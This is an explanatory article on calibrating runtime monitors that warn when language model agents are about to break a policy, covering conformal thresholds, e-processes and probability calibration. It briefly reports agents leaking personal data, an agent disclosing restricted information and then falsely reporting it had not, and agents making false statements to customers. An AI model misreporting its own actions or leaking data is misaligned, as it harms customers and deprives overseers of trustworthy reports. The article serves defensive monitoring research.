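# Calibrated early warning of policy violations by language model agents

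## What an early warning for a language model agent has to do

A language model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending a message, and uses the result of each action to choose the next. Companies that deploy agents give them rules to follow, and an agent can break a rule partway through a task and still complete it. An early warning is a signal, raised while the agent is still working, that it is on course to break a rule. Whoever receives the warning must decide whether to stop the agent, and so needs to know how often such warnings are wrong. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, can limit certain error rates for any model that produces the warnings and any distribution of the data, as long as past runs and the current one are statistically interchangeable.

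The need for early warning has grown as agents have become able to do more. According to Srikumar and Nguyen's *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (2026), the share of agents' tools that act directly, by editing files, running code or moving money, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. They also mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. The policy literature uses a broader term, real-time failure detection, which Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025) defines as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or calls in a person.

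### A customer-support agent

A typical agent runs in a loop. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes an agent that Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) built for a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. In this agent, the model reasons about what to do, calls a tool, observes the result and reasons again, until it finishes the task or reaches a limit. Each action leaves its own entry in a log, so a second program, the monitor, can follow the work as it happens.

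A retailer might have a support agent that can look up orders, open customer records and send email. One rule forbids the agent from sending personal data outside the company. It may open records because it needs them to help customers, and it may email suppliers because they trace lost parcels. The table below shows how a case might go when a customer writes that her laptop has not arrived, with invented monitor scores in the last column.

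| Step | Action | Result | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the order | Order number, product, supplier | 0.05 |
| 2 | Open the customer's record | Name, home address, phone number | 0.30 |
| 3 | Look up the supplier's contact | An email address outside the company | 0.45 |
| 4 | Read recent messages from the supplier | A request for "customer details" to trace the parcel | 0.70 |
| 5 | Email the supplier, pasting in the whole record | Email sent | 0.95 |
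| 6 | Tell the customer that the supplier is tracing the parcel | Case closed | 0.95 |

The agent was allowed to read the record and to email a supplier, but including the record in the email is a leak. If the agent had sent only the order number at step 5, it would not have broken the rule, even though the first four steps would have been identical. The case adapts an example from *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026), in which an agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to an outsider.

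A breach of this kind can be tested exactly. In *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026), a matrix records which private facts the task authorises each tool to receive, and a disclosure is excessive when a call's arguments contain a fact not authorised for that tool. The retailer's rule is the same, with an outside recipient in place of the tool. Other rules concern the order of actions. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 rules for a flight-booking agent, including one that requires the customer to confirm before the agent changes a booking. They paired each rule with a checker that reads the full log. Sixteen of the checkers are mechanical. The other four require judgement, such as deciding whether a customer's reply amounts to explicit confirmation, and a language model helped make these judgements during training.

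Some violations depend on facts that the agent's log does not contain. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes an assistant that shares an onboarding folder with a new engineer, as the user asked. One blandly titled file in the folder is a headcount document restricted to human resources and management. In another case, an agent reads a document cleared for partners, then a confidential quarterly report, and sends an outside partner a summary of both. Each reading looks harmless. A monitor with only the agent's log could not reliably tell such episodes from innocent ones, however good its statistics. It would also need the company's access records.

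### Alarms, errors and notice

An *episode* is one complete run, here steps 1 to 6, and a *prefix* is the part of it that has happened so far. The *violation time* is the step at which the agent breaks the rule, here step 5. An episode is *violating* if it contains a violation and *compliant* otherwise. After each step, the monitor computes a *risk score* for the prefix, which is higher for more suspicious prefixes. It raises an *alarm* the first time the score passes a fixed *threshold*. The *lead time* is the number of steps from the alarm to the violation.

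With a threshold of 0.6, the alarm in the example comes at step 4 and the lead time is one step. A threshold of 0.25 moves the alarm to step 2 and increases the lead time to three steps. But the agent has to open the customer's record for nearly every enquiry about a late parcel, so an alarm at that point would also sound in many compliant episodes. With a threshold of 0.9, the alarm comes only at step 5, after the email has gone. That alarm counts as a miss because nobody can recall the email. Partnership on AI lists sending communications among an agent's irreversible actions, along with financial transactions and deleting data.

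Two error rates describe the alarm over many episodes. The *false alarm rate* is the share of compliant episodes in which the monitor ever raises an alarm, and the *miss rate* is the share of violating episodes in which it raises none in time. Because an alarm at any step counts, a monitor with a 10% chance of a false alarm at each step, independently of the other steps, would have a false alarm rate of 47% over six-step episodes.

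The chance that a given alarm is right depends on the false alarm rate, the miss rate and the *base rate*, which is the share of all episodes that are violating. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 episodes are violating, a base rate of 2%, and that the monitor has a false alarm rate of 10% and a miss rate of 20%. It raises 98 false alarms and 16 correct ones, so about one alarm in seven is right. At a base rate of 20%, the same error rates give 80 false alarms and 160 correct ones, so two in three are right. Test collections can mislead on this point because their designers choose the base rate. Wu and Gong's benchmark, for example, has 60 violation cases and 60 safe ones.

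To set a threshold, the retailer needs a *calibration set* of past episodes that it has labelled as compliant or violating and kept out of the monitor's training. These labels can be wrong. When Wu and Gong reviewed 600 logs by hand, they changed 32 of the labels, which had come from the design of the test cases. An agent's own account is not a reliable substitute for labelling. In one refund case, Baek and colleagues watched an agent disclose a customer's internal risk flags to that customer and then report that it had not revealed them. Any statistical limit on errors is relative to the labels, so it does not cover a type of leak that the labeller overlooks.

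### Two measures that set no threshold

Papers on monitors usually report how well the risk score ranks cases. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this as the probability that a randomly drawn violating case scores higher than a randomly drawn compliant one (*Metrics reloaded*, 2022). It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, averages precision (the share of alarms that are correct) over all levels of recall (the share of violating cases that the alarm catches). An uninformative score has an AUPRC equal to the base rate, so an AUPRC of 0.3 is good when 2% of cases are violating but no better than chance when 30% are.

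Both measures average over thresholds, and for that reason neither picks one out. The formulas in McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, make this visible. Let t be the score of a randomly drawn violating case, and FPR(t) the share of compliant cases that score above t. Then

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − P(compliant) × E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)]

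where E is the average over all the values that t can take. The threshold has disappeared into the average. Halve every score in the example and the ranking stays as it was, along with AUROC and AUPRC, but a threshold of 0.6 now never produces an alarm.

Researchers disagree about which measure suits rare events. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) favours the precision–recall curve when one class is rare, because a low false positive rate can still mean many false positives. McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on which mistakes do the most harm, not on rarity alone. They also distinguish comparing models in the abstract, when nobody yet knows the threshold or the harm from each kind of mistake, from deploying a model, when somebody can estimate both. A retailer that switches on an alarm is deploying a model, so it can make these estimates.

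### Finishing the task by breaking the rule

An agent can complete its task and still violate a policy, as in the example, where the supplier got what it asked for, the customer got an answer and the case closed. Most published monitors predict task failure rather than policy violations, probably because failure labels are easier to get. A benchmark records success or failure at the end of every run, but someone has to write a checker or read the log to find a violation.

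Policy violations and task failures often occur separately. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checked 359 runs of retail support agents against five rules and found violations in 21 of the 265 successful runs and 19 of the 94 failed ones. A perfect predictor of failure would have missed more than half of the runs with violations, and an alarm on any of the 21 successful runs with violations would have counted as false.

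Baek and colleagues tested a case close to the running example. A customer asks about a delayed laptop and presses for the supplier's identity and prices, which the agent may not disclose. The Singapore institute ran each of three models ten times. Two models met every criterion for handling the enquiry correctly, but none of their runs met every criterion for handling the data safely. The third model was slightly less correct but safe in every run.

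*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports a much higher figure for successes of this kind, which it calls corrupt. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark with airline and retail tasks, between 27% and 78% of three models' successes involved some breach of procedure. The count includes false statements to customers about policies or data and disregard of a customer's stated wishes, as well as forbidden actions, and a language model did the judging. The figure is too high as an estimate of how often agents break a rule about actions.

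Failure without violation is also common. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) covers 2,640 trials of business-software tasks that carried at least one prohibition. Of these, 876 failed, but 644 of the failures respected every prohibition and missed some other requirement. An alarm that perfectly predicted failure would therefore have stopped 876 runs to catch the 232 with violations. Agents also sometimes comply only because they are incompetent, since an agent that never gets as far as writing an email cannot leak anything in it. Baek and colleagues therefore recorded separately how often a safety criterion never came into play. False alarm rates need the same caution, because a low rate is easy to achieve on a calibration set full of episodes that stalled at step 1.

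### When past episodes are a guide to the next one

The retailer sets its threshold on old episodes and uses it on new ones. This step assumes *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the calibration episodes and the new one is equally probable, so the new episode does not differ systematically from the others. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) identify this as the fundamental requirement of the method in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than the more familiar one that the data are independent draws from one distribution.

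Suppose the retailer takes all of last month's episodes, picks 500 at random for calibration and tests the alarm on another picked at random from the rest. Exchangeability holds, because chance alone decided which episode went where. Now suppose it collects the 500, replaces the agent's language model with a newer one and watches the next live case. If the new model opens records in a different order or writes longer emails, exchangeability fails. The monitor would still produce scores and the threshold would still be 0.6, but the error rate measured on the old episodes would no longer be guaranteed for new ones.

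The unit here is the whole episode, because steps within an episode are not exchangeable. The email at step 5 depends on the record at step 2, so their order matters.

### What "calibrated" can mean

Partnership on AI warns that poorly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm operators or miss critical failures. Here "calibrated" means little more than "well adjusted", but in the statistical literature it can refer to any of three properties, and a monitor may have one without the others.

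An *average guarantee* limits an error rate on average over possible calibration sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the standard form for prediction sets, which are sets of possible answers. The set contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α, where the user chooses α and the probability is taken over both the calibration data and the new case. For an alarm, this means that a new compliant episode triggers it with probability at most α. If a hundred retailers use the same agent and monitor, and each draws its own calibration set and chooses a 10% limit, their false alarm rates should average 10% or less. One retailer may have a rate of 7% and another 14%, and neither can learn its own rate from the guarantee.

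A *high-confidence guarantee* addresses that worry by adding a second number, δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the calibration set yields a threshold whose false alarm rate is at most α. If δ is 5%, we would expect at least 95 of the hundred retailers to be within the 10% limit. The guarantee requires a higher threshold, so the retailers get later alarms and miss more violations.

When a monitor's score is itself a *calibrated probability*, the agent goes on to break the rule after 70% of the prefixes scored 0.7. The person deciding whether to interrupt at step 4 would most like to know this probability, and an error rate does not provide it. In the arithmetic above, an alarm with a 10% false alarm rate was right one time in seven or two times in three, depending on the base rate.

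A monitor can have one of these properties without another. A monitor that gives every prefix the score 0.02, when 2% of episodes are violating, is perfectly calibrated but useless as an alarm. A monitor that counts the personal details the agent has read produces no probability, yet the retailer can choose a threshold for that count that keeps false alarms under 10%. Lead time can also vary when the other properties are held fixed. Two monitors can respect the same limit on false alarms while one sounds at step 2 and the other at step 4, one action before the agent sends the email.

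## What the theorems guarantee about an alarm

The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the length of an episode. If each step of a compliant episode has a 5% chance of setting off the alarm, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one false alarm over T steps is 1 − 0.95^T. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that this is 22.6% for 5 steps, 40.1% for 10 and 64.2% for 20.

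In practice, one high score tends to follow another, so the steps are not independent. Gao notes that if nothing is known about the dependence, a per-step false alarm rate of p only places the per-episode rate between p and T × p, where T is the number of steps. With 10 steps at 5% each, the per-episode rate could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. Scoring more individual steps does not narrow this range, because it does not show how errors cluster within episodes. The per-episode rate matters to the retailer because each false alarm interrupts a customer's case.

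### One number per episode

The alarm sounds during an episode if and only if the episode's highest score passes the threshold. The retailer can therefore replace each sequence of scores with its maximum and choose a threshold for that number. In the laptop case the maximum is 0.95. Episodes may differ in length, and the scores within an episode may depend on one another in any way, because the maximum already reflects both. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for language model agents, and *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses it for robots.

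Suppose the retailer has 199 compliant episodes and wants a false alarm rate of 5%. It sorts their maxima from smallest to largest and sets the threshold at the 190th, which is also the tenth largest. A new compliant episode causes a false alarm if its maximum exceeds this threshold, which happens exactly when it is among the ten largest of all 200 maxima. If the 200 episodes are exchangeable and no two maxima are equal, the new maximum is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the order. The false alarm rate is therefore 10 in 200, or 5%, on average over possible calibration sets.

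For n compliant episodes and a limit α, the threshold is the k-th smallest maximum, with

k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

P(new maximum > threshold) = 1 − k/(n + 1) ≤ α

This is called the split conformal threshold because the retailer splits its labelled episodes between training and calibration. The 1 in n + 1 counts the new episode, and it matters when n is small. If a retailer has 20 calibration episodes and picks a threshold that only one of them (5%) would have passed, a new episode would pass it with probability 2/21, or 9.5%.

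For the same reason, the alarm needs a minimum number of episodes. If k is larger than n, no old maximum is high enough, and Angelopoulos and colleagues set the threshold to infinity, so the alarm never sounds. A 5% limit needs at least 19 compliant episodes. With exactly 19, the threshold is the largest maximum among them, and a new compliant episode's maximum exceeds it one time in 20.

The argument fails if the retailer trains the monitor on the calibration episodes. The monitor would probably fit them too closely and give them lower scores than new compliant episodes, so the threshold would be too low.

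Tied scores also need care, because language models often produce risk scores in round numbers. Suppose the tenth-largest maximum is 0.9, and 30 of the 199 calibration episodes have a maximum of 0.9 or more. An alarm that sounds only above 0.9 keeps to the limit, but one that also sounds at 0.9 would have gone off in 15% of those 199 episodes.

### Alarms as losses

Conformal risk control extends the rank argument from yes-or-no errors to losses of any size up to some maximum B. Let L_i(λ) be the loss in episode i when the threshold is λ, and suppose that raising the threshold never increases it. The method, from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), takes the smallest λ for which

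(L_1(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

and the expected loss in a new episode is then at most α.

In the proof, a hypothetical retailer knows the new episode's loss in advance and uses it in the average in place of B. Since that loss is at most B, this retailer would choose the same threshold or a lower one. At that threshold the n + 1 losses average at most α, and by exchangeability the new episode's loss is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected value is at most α. The real threshold is at least as high, so the expected loss there is also at most α.

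*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to alarms on language model output. The loss is 1 if the alarm ever sounds in a safe sequence and 0 if it does not, so the maximum loss, B, is 1. With 199 compliant episodes and a 5% limit, the condition becomes (number of false alarms + 1)/200 ≤ 0.05, which allows nine false alarms in the calibration set. The smallest threshold that only nine episodes' maximum scores exceed is the tenth-largest maximum. For a yes-or-no alarm, conformal risk control therefore gives the same threshold and average guarantee as the rank argument.

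The extra generality helps when some false alarms do more harm than others. The retailer could define the loss as the share of a compliant episode's steps remaining when the alarm stops it. A false stop at step 2 of 6 would then have a loss of 0.67, and one at step 5 would have a loss of 0.17. A higher threshold can only delay the alarm, so raising the threshold never increases the loss and the theorem applies.

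The standard conformal risk control guarantee does not apply to a loss that adds penalties for missed violations and false alarms, because raising the alarm threshold increases the first and reduces the second. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the proof into two steps: a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises makes the choice of threshold stable, and stability limits the risk. A combined loss can therefore still have a guarantee if someone proves stability another way.

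### A guarantee for the calibration set in hand

An average guarantee does not show how far one retailer's false alarm rate may be from the average. If the episodes are independent draws from one distribution and the scores are continuous, this rate follows an exact Beta distribution over possible calibration sets. When the alarm threshold is the r-th largest of n maxima, the distribution has parameters r and n − r + 1 and mean r/(n + 1).

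For the tenth-largest of 199, the mean rate is 5%, matching the rank argument, but the rate is above 5% for 46% of calibration sets and above about 7.8% for one set in twenty. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual conformal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the tail shows how often a calibration set gives a rate well above the mean.

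Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, found the same problem in simulations. They generated 1,000 data sets and in each chose the lowest threshold with an observed false alarm rate of at most 5%. The true rate was below 5% in only about half of the data sets, and cross-validation did no better.

Their remedy is a higher threshold, which they choose with the binomial distribution. Let q be the ideal threshold, the one that exactly 5% of compliant episodes pass. The retailer does not know q, but it can limit the chance of choosing a threshold below it. The k-th smallest maximum lies below q only if at least k of the n maxima do. Each maximum does so with probability 0.95, independently of the others, so

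P(false alarm rate > 5%) = P(Binomial(n, 0.95) ≥ k)

The retailer takes the smallest k for which this probability is at most δ. With 199 episodes and δ = 5%, k is 195, which corresponds to the fifth-largest maximum.

| Threshold, out of 199 maxima | Average false alarm rate | Chance that the rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Tenth-largest | 5.0% | 46% |
| Sixth-largest | 3.0% | 6.4% |
| Fifth-largest | 2.5% | 2.7% |

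With the fifth-largest maximum, the average false alarm rate is 2.5%, half the rate the retailer was willing to accept. A larger calibration set brings the average closer to the accepted rate, because the false alarm rate then varies less from one calibration set to another.

The minimum sample size is also larger. Even the highest of the n maxima falls below q with probability (1 − α)^n, so the retailer needs n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α) to keep that probability at or below δ.

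| Limit on false alarms | Episodes for the average guarantee | Episodes for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |

(Tong and colleagues print 45 for a 10% limit at 95% confidence and 29 for a 5% limit at 90% confidence. Their own formula gives these two figures the other way round.)

The high-confidence bound requires independent calibration episodes because it relies on a binomial count. Gao warns that exchangeability, which is enough for the rank argument, is not enough for this bound. Ten attempts by an agent at the same task therefore do not count as ten episodes. In one of Gao's tests, on a web agent, there were only 23 independent compliant cases for calibration. That was too few even for a 10% limit, so Gao set no threshold.

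These results predate language models. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) traces the Beta distribution of coverage to the classical tolerance limits of the statistician Samuel Wilks. Sadhuka and colleagues apply the binomial rule to episode maxima. Schirmer and colleagues use a more general bound, which also covers graded losses but is slightly looser for yes-or-no losses. With 199 episodes, it would require the fourth-largest maximum.

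A high-confidence guarantee also implies an average one, because a false alarm rate that is at most α except with probability δ is at most α + δ on average. Sadhuka and colleagues start from a limit on this total and give nine tenths of it to α and one tenth to δ. For a total of 5%, this takes at least 116 compliant episodes, while bounding the average directly takes only 19, so a retailer that only wants the average guarantee has no reason to derive it from the high-confidence one.

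### Evidence that accumulates over an episode

So far the risk score has been given, and only the threshold had to be chosen. An e-process is a score that keeps a running measure of evidence, and probability theory provides a threshold for it without a calibration set.

The basic case is a *test martingale*, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes as the wealth of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis. Here the hypothesis is that the episode is compliant. The gambler starts with 1, cannot go into debt, and bets on each new score at odds that are fair if the hypothesis is true. In a compliant episode, the gambler's expected wealth after the next step therefore equals their current wealth. An e-process is a non-negative process that, for each distribution the hypothesis allows, never exceeds some test martingale for that distribution.

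Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, limits how often such a gambler gets rich by luck:

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

For α = 5%, the alarm threshold is a wealth of 20. Every bet is fair, so a gambler who plans to stop on reaching 20 still has an expected wealth of at most 1. If p is the probability of reaching 20, the expected wealth is at least 20p, so p is at most 5%. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) calls this result a time-uniform version of Markov's inequality, which on its own gives the same bound only for one fixed moment. Because the time-uniform bound covers all steps together, the retailer can check after every step, however long the episode runs, and the probability of a false alarm during the episode is still at most 5%.

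The best bets come from the density ratio, which is the probability of the scores so far if the episode is violating, divided by their probability if it is compliant. Suppose a monitor labels each step high or low, independently of the others, and 10% of steps are high in compliant episodes and 40% in violating ones. A high step multiplies the ratio by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and a low step multiplies it by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. In a compliant episode the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the ratio is a test martingale. Starting from 1, the ratio reaches 16 after two high steps in a row and 64 after a third.

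In violating episodes, no other e-process has a larger expected logarithm than this one, whatever the stopping rule. We use the logarithm because evidence multiplies from step to step. If the steps are independent, the logarithm's expected growth per step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how different they are. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) gives this as the optimal rate. In the example the divergence is 0.31 and the logarithm of the threshold, 20, is 3.0, so a typical violating episode would need about ten steps to reach the threshold, but the laptop case ended after six.

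The threshold 1/α is also stricter than necessary for short episodes. In the example, the ratio for a compliant episode reaches 20 within six steps with probability 0.9%, far below the permitted 5%. This is partly because the ratio can overshoot the threshold, as when it jumps from 16 to 64, and partly because some episodes end before the ratio has had time to climb. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) replaces the inequality with an exact equation for a fixed number of steps and shows that a threshold below 1/α can be valid if one can compute the equation's terms. Lowering the threshold to 10 in the example gives a false alarm rate of 3.6% and raises the share of violating episodes that trigger an alarm within six steps from 32% to 52%.

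All this assumes that the retailer knows both distributions, but it has to estimate them. Suppose it believes that 5% of steps in compliant episodes are high when 10% are. A high step then multiplies the ratio by 8 and a low step by 0.63, so the expected multiplier in a compliant episode is 1.37. Because this is above 1, Ville's inequality no longer applies. Over ten steps the ratio reaches 20 in 9.6% of compliant episodes, nearly twice the limit. A mistake about the violating episodes would be less serious. If the retailer took their share of high steps to be 70%, the expected multiplier in a compliant episode would still be 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 1. The limit on false alarms would still hold, but the alarm would be slower to detect violations.

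Sadhuka and colleagues therefore treat the estimated ratio as one more score and calibrate its maximum. They divide the labelled episodes in two. On one part they train a classifier for each step, which estimates the probability that the episode will fail given the scores so far, and convert that probability into a ratio:

ratio = (odds of failure given the scores) / (odds of failure before any scores)

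They set the threshold on the other part using the binomial rule. The false alarm limit then holds no matter how poor the estimate is, and a good estimate should bring earlier alarms. In their experiments, a threshold based on Ville's inequality alone exceeded its false alarm limit on several datasets.

By the same conversion, an episode whose ratio is at the threshold of 20 has only a 29% probability of violation when the base rate is 2%.

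### A threshold that changes from step to step

Risk scores may rise during any episode, even a compliant one. By step 5 the support agent has read more personal data than at step 1, so it has more to leak. The maximum score then comes from the late steps, and a constant threshold may be too high for any score at step 2 to reach.

Functional conformal bands let the threshold follow the normal course of the scores. Römer and colleagues take the construction from *The Importance of Being a Band* (2021). They divide the successful episodes into two parts and use the first to compute the average score μ(t) at each step t. They also choose a scale s(t), which says how much room to allow at that step. For each episode in the second part they compute the largest scaled deviation,

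R = maximum over t of |score(t) − μ(t)| / s(t)

and set a threshold c for R by rank, as before. The alarm sounds at step t if the score passes μ(t) + c × s(t).

Suppose compliant episodes have average scores of 0.20 at step 2 and 0.50 at step 4, with scales of 0.05 and 0.10, and c is 3. The thresholds are then 0.35 and 0.80. A score of 0.40 at step 2 would set off the alarm, but a score of 0.70 at step 4 would not.

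The guarantee still holds because R is again one number per episode. It holds for any scale chosen without looking at the second part of the data. A poor scale makes the band wide and the alarm late, but does not raise the false alarm rate above the limit. Episodes used to draw the band can't also be used to set the threshold, so if the retailer uses 100 of its 199 episodes for the band, it has 99 left for the threshold.

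The rank still needs a correction for the new episode. Römer and colleagues include this correction in their theorem for constant thresholds but use the plain quantile in their theorem for bands. With ten episodes and a 10% limit, the plain quantile is the ninth smallest deviation, and a new compliant episode exceeds it 18% of the time.

If each step is calibrated separately instead of with a band, so that 5% of compliant episodes cross the threshold at each step, false alarms accumulate and the share of compliant episodes with at least one can exceed 5%. *Conformal Prediction Bands for Multivariate Functional Data* (2021) points out that a band valid for the whole curve is valid at each point, but that the converse need not hold. Römer and colleagues also tried separate thresholds for each step, but say their guarantee does not cover them.

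An alarm can combine two scores, one for unfamiliar observations and one for uncertain actions, and sound only when both exceed their thresholds. If each score alone has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, so does the combination, because each of its false alarms is also a false alarm for both scores. An alarm that sounds when either score exceeds its threshold could have a false alarm rate of up to 10%.

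### What a useless score still satisfies

Suppose the retailer's monitor draws a random number at the start of each episode and reports it as the risk score at every step. The retailer calibrates it on 199 compliant episodes, and the false alarm rate is exactly 5%, as the theorem guarantees. The monitor also catches 5% of violating episodes. If 2% of episodes violate the policy, 1,000 episodes would produce, on average, 49 false alarms and 1 correct alarm. A monitor that caught 80% of violations at the same false alarm rate would produce 49 false alarms and 16 correct ones.

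An alarm that never sounds does even better on the guarantee, since its false alarm rate is zero, as Sadhuka and colleagues observe. Tong and colleagues explain that proving that a miss rate is the lowest possible requires assumptions about the data. Adding calibration episodes does not improve a poor score either. Gao stresses that the minimum of 59 episodes only makes a finite threshold possible and gives no information about detection. Schirmer and colleagues note that the quality of the input signal limits how well the monitor can perform.

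The limit also applies to compliant episodes as a whole, not to each kind of request. If four in five of them are delivery enquiries and the rest are refund requests, an overall false-alarm rate of 5% could mean 2% for deliveries and 17% for refunds. To limit both rates to 5%, the retailer would have to calibrate the two kinds separately, with at least 19 compliant episodes of each. The guarantee also fails if the retailer calibrates ten monitors on the same episodes and keeps the one that looks best on them, because those episodes then helped choose the score and the new episode did not.

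Some other limits are harder to meet with an uninformative score. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) studies systems that withhold some outputs to limit the error rate among the rest. If the error rate without withholding is μ and the target is a smaller α, the system must withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of its outputs. The same bound applies to stopping episodes. If 20% of a retailer's episodes would contain a violation and it wants violations in at most 5% of the episodes it lets run, it must stop at least 16% of all episodes, even with a perfect monitor. With an uninformative score, it can meet that target only by stopping every episode.

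## Whether the probability of a violation can be calibrated

The thresholds so far came from compliant episodes alone, so they don't reflect how often the retailer's agent breaks the rule. That base rate affects the chance that an alarm is right, as the earlier arithmetic with 2% and 20% showed.

The effect is larger when the base rates lie further apart. Suppose that one agent breaks the rule in 0.8% of its episodes and another in 50.9%, and that a monitor detects 80% of violating episodes and has a false alarm rate of 5% with either agent. For a base rate b, Bayes' rule gives

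P(violating | alarm) = 0.80 × b / (0.80 × b + 0.05 × (1 − b))

| Base rate | Correct alarms per 1,000 episodes | False alarms per 1,000 episodes | Chance of a violation after an alarm | Chance of a violation without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 6 | 50 | 11% | 0.2% |
| 50.9% | 407 | 25 | 94% | 18% |

With the same limit on false alarms, 11% of alarms are correct for one agent and 94% for the other. A violation is more likely in an episode of the second agent without an alarm than in an episode of the first agent with one.

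In both rows, an alarm multiplies the odds of a violation by 16, which is the detection rate (0.80) divided by the false-alarm rate (0.05). The base rate determines the odds before the alarm. A conformal threshold limits only the false-alarm rate.

A retailer that has measured its base rate and detection rate can do this calculation. However, the calculation gives every alarm the same probability, whether the score is just above the threshold or far above it. To attach a probability to each score, the retailer has to calibrate the scores.

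### Counting violations among similar scores

The simplest method is histogram binning, which Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, analyse without assumptions about the shape of the data. The retailer takes the score at one fixed step, say step 4, from past episodes that had not broken the rule by then. It needs compliant and violating episodes in the proportions in which they occur, and it proceeds as follows:

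1. Set some episodes aside and use their scores to divide the scale into bins that each hold about the same number of episodes.
2. Sort the remaining episodes into these bins.
3. Compute the share of episodes in each bin that went on to break the rule.
4. When a new episode reaches step 4, find the bin for its score and report that bin's share.

Suppose 1,000 episodes remain after the first step, 20 of them with violations, and they are divided by score into five bins of 200. From the lowest bin to the highest, the bins contain 0, 1, 1, 3 and 15 violating episodes. If the laptop case, with a score of 0.70, falls into the top bin, the retailer reports a probability of 15/200, or 7.5%. An episode with a score of 0.95 would get the same 7.5%. Narrower bins would separate the two, but each would hold fewer episodes.

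Hoeffding's inequality shows how much the number of episodes matters. If a bin holds n independent episodes, then with probability at least 1 − δ the observed share differs from the true one by at most

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

At 95% confidence, 100 episodes are enough to estimate the violation frequency to within about 0.14, and reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 18,400 episodes. The retailer's top bin has 200 episodes, which gives an error of 0.096, so the true probability behind the reported 7.5% could be anything up to 17%. To reduce that error to 0.01, the retailer would need 18,400 episodes in the top fifth of its scores, or about 92,000 labelled episodes in all.

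Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, a frequency near 50%, so its bound is loose for rare events. If 100 episodes contain no violation, the exact binomial calculation puts the true frequency below 3% with 95% confidence. The bound that Gupta and colleagues use is also tighter for rare events, because it includes the observed variance. For five bins at once, 2,000 episodes without a violation give an error of 0.009 with this bound and 0.036 with Hoeffding's inequality. Establishing that a low score is safe therefore takes far fewer episodes than measuring precisely how dangerous a high score is.

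### Two probabilities instead of one

Isotonic regression derives the bins from the data, assuming only that a higher score should not mean a lower probability. It goes through the calibration episodes in order of score and, wherever a group has a larger share of violations than the next group up, merges the two. Used directly, it can overfit the calibration episodes, and Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015) note in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* that it often gives miscalibrated probabilities.

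The Venn–Abers predictor, introduced by Vovk and Petej (2012) in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, corrects this by running the regression twice. It adds the new episode to the calibration set, labeled compliant in one run and violating in the other, and outputs both results. The table shows a calibration set of six episodes and a new one with a score of 0.7.

| Risk score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 (new) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
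|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating? | no | no | no | yes | unknown | no | yes |
| Fit if the new episode is compliant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Fit if the new episode is violating | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

In both fits, the method merges the episodes scored 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, because a violation at 0.6 scored lower than a compliant episode at 0.8. The fraction of violations in the group is 1/3 if the new episode is compliant and 2/3 if it is violating, so the predictor returns that pair. With more calibration episodes, one extra label changes the fit less. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration* (2025) confirms that the set of predictions shrinks to a single point as the sample grows.

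Vovk and Petej prove that, of the two probabilities, the one computed with the new episode's real label is perfectly calibrated for any number of calibration episodes. With that label, each fitted value is the share of violations in a group of episodes. If the episodes are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any member of its group, so its chance of being a violation equals that share. They also prove that, under mild conditions, every method with this property contains a predictor of the same general type. But nobody knows the real label while the episode is running, so nobody knows which of the two probabilities is the calibrated one.

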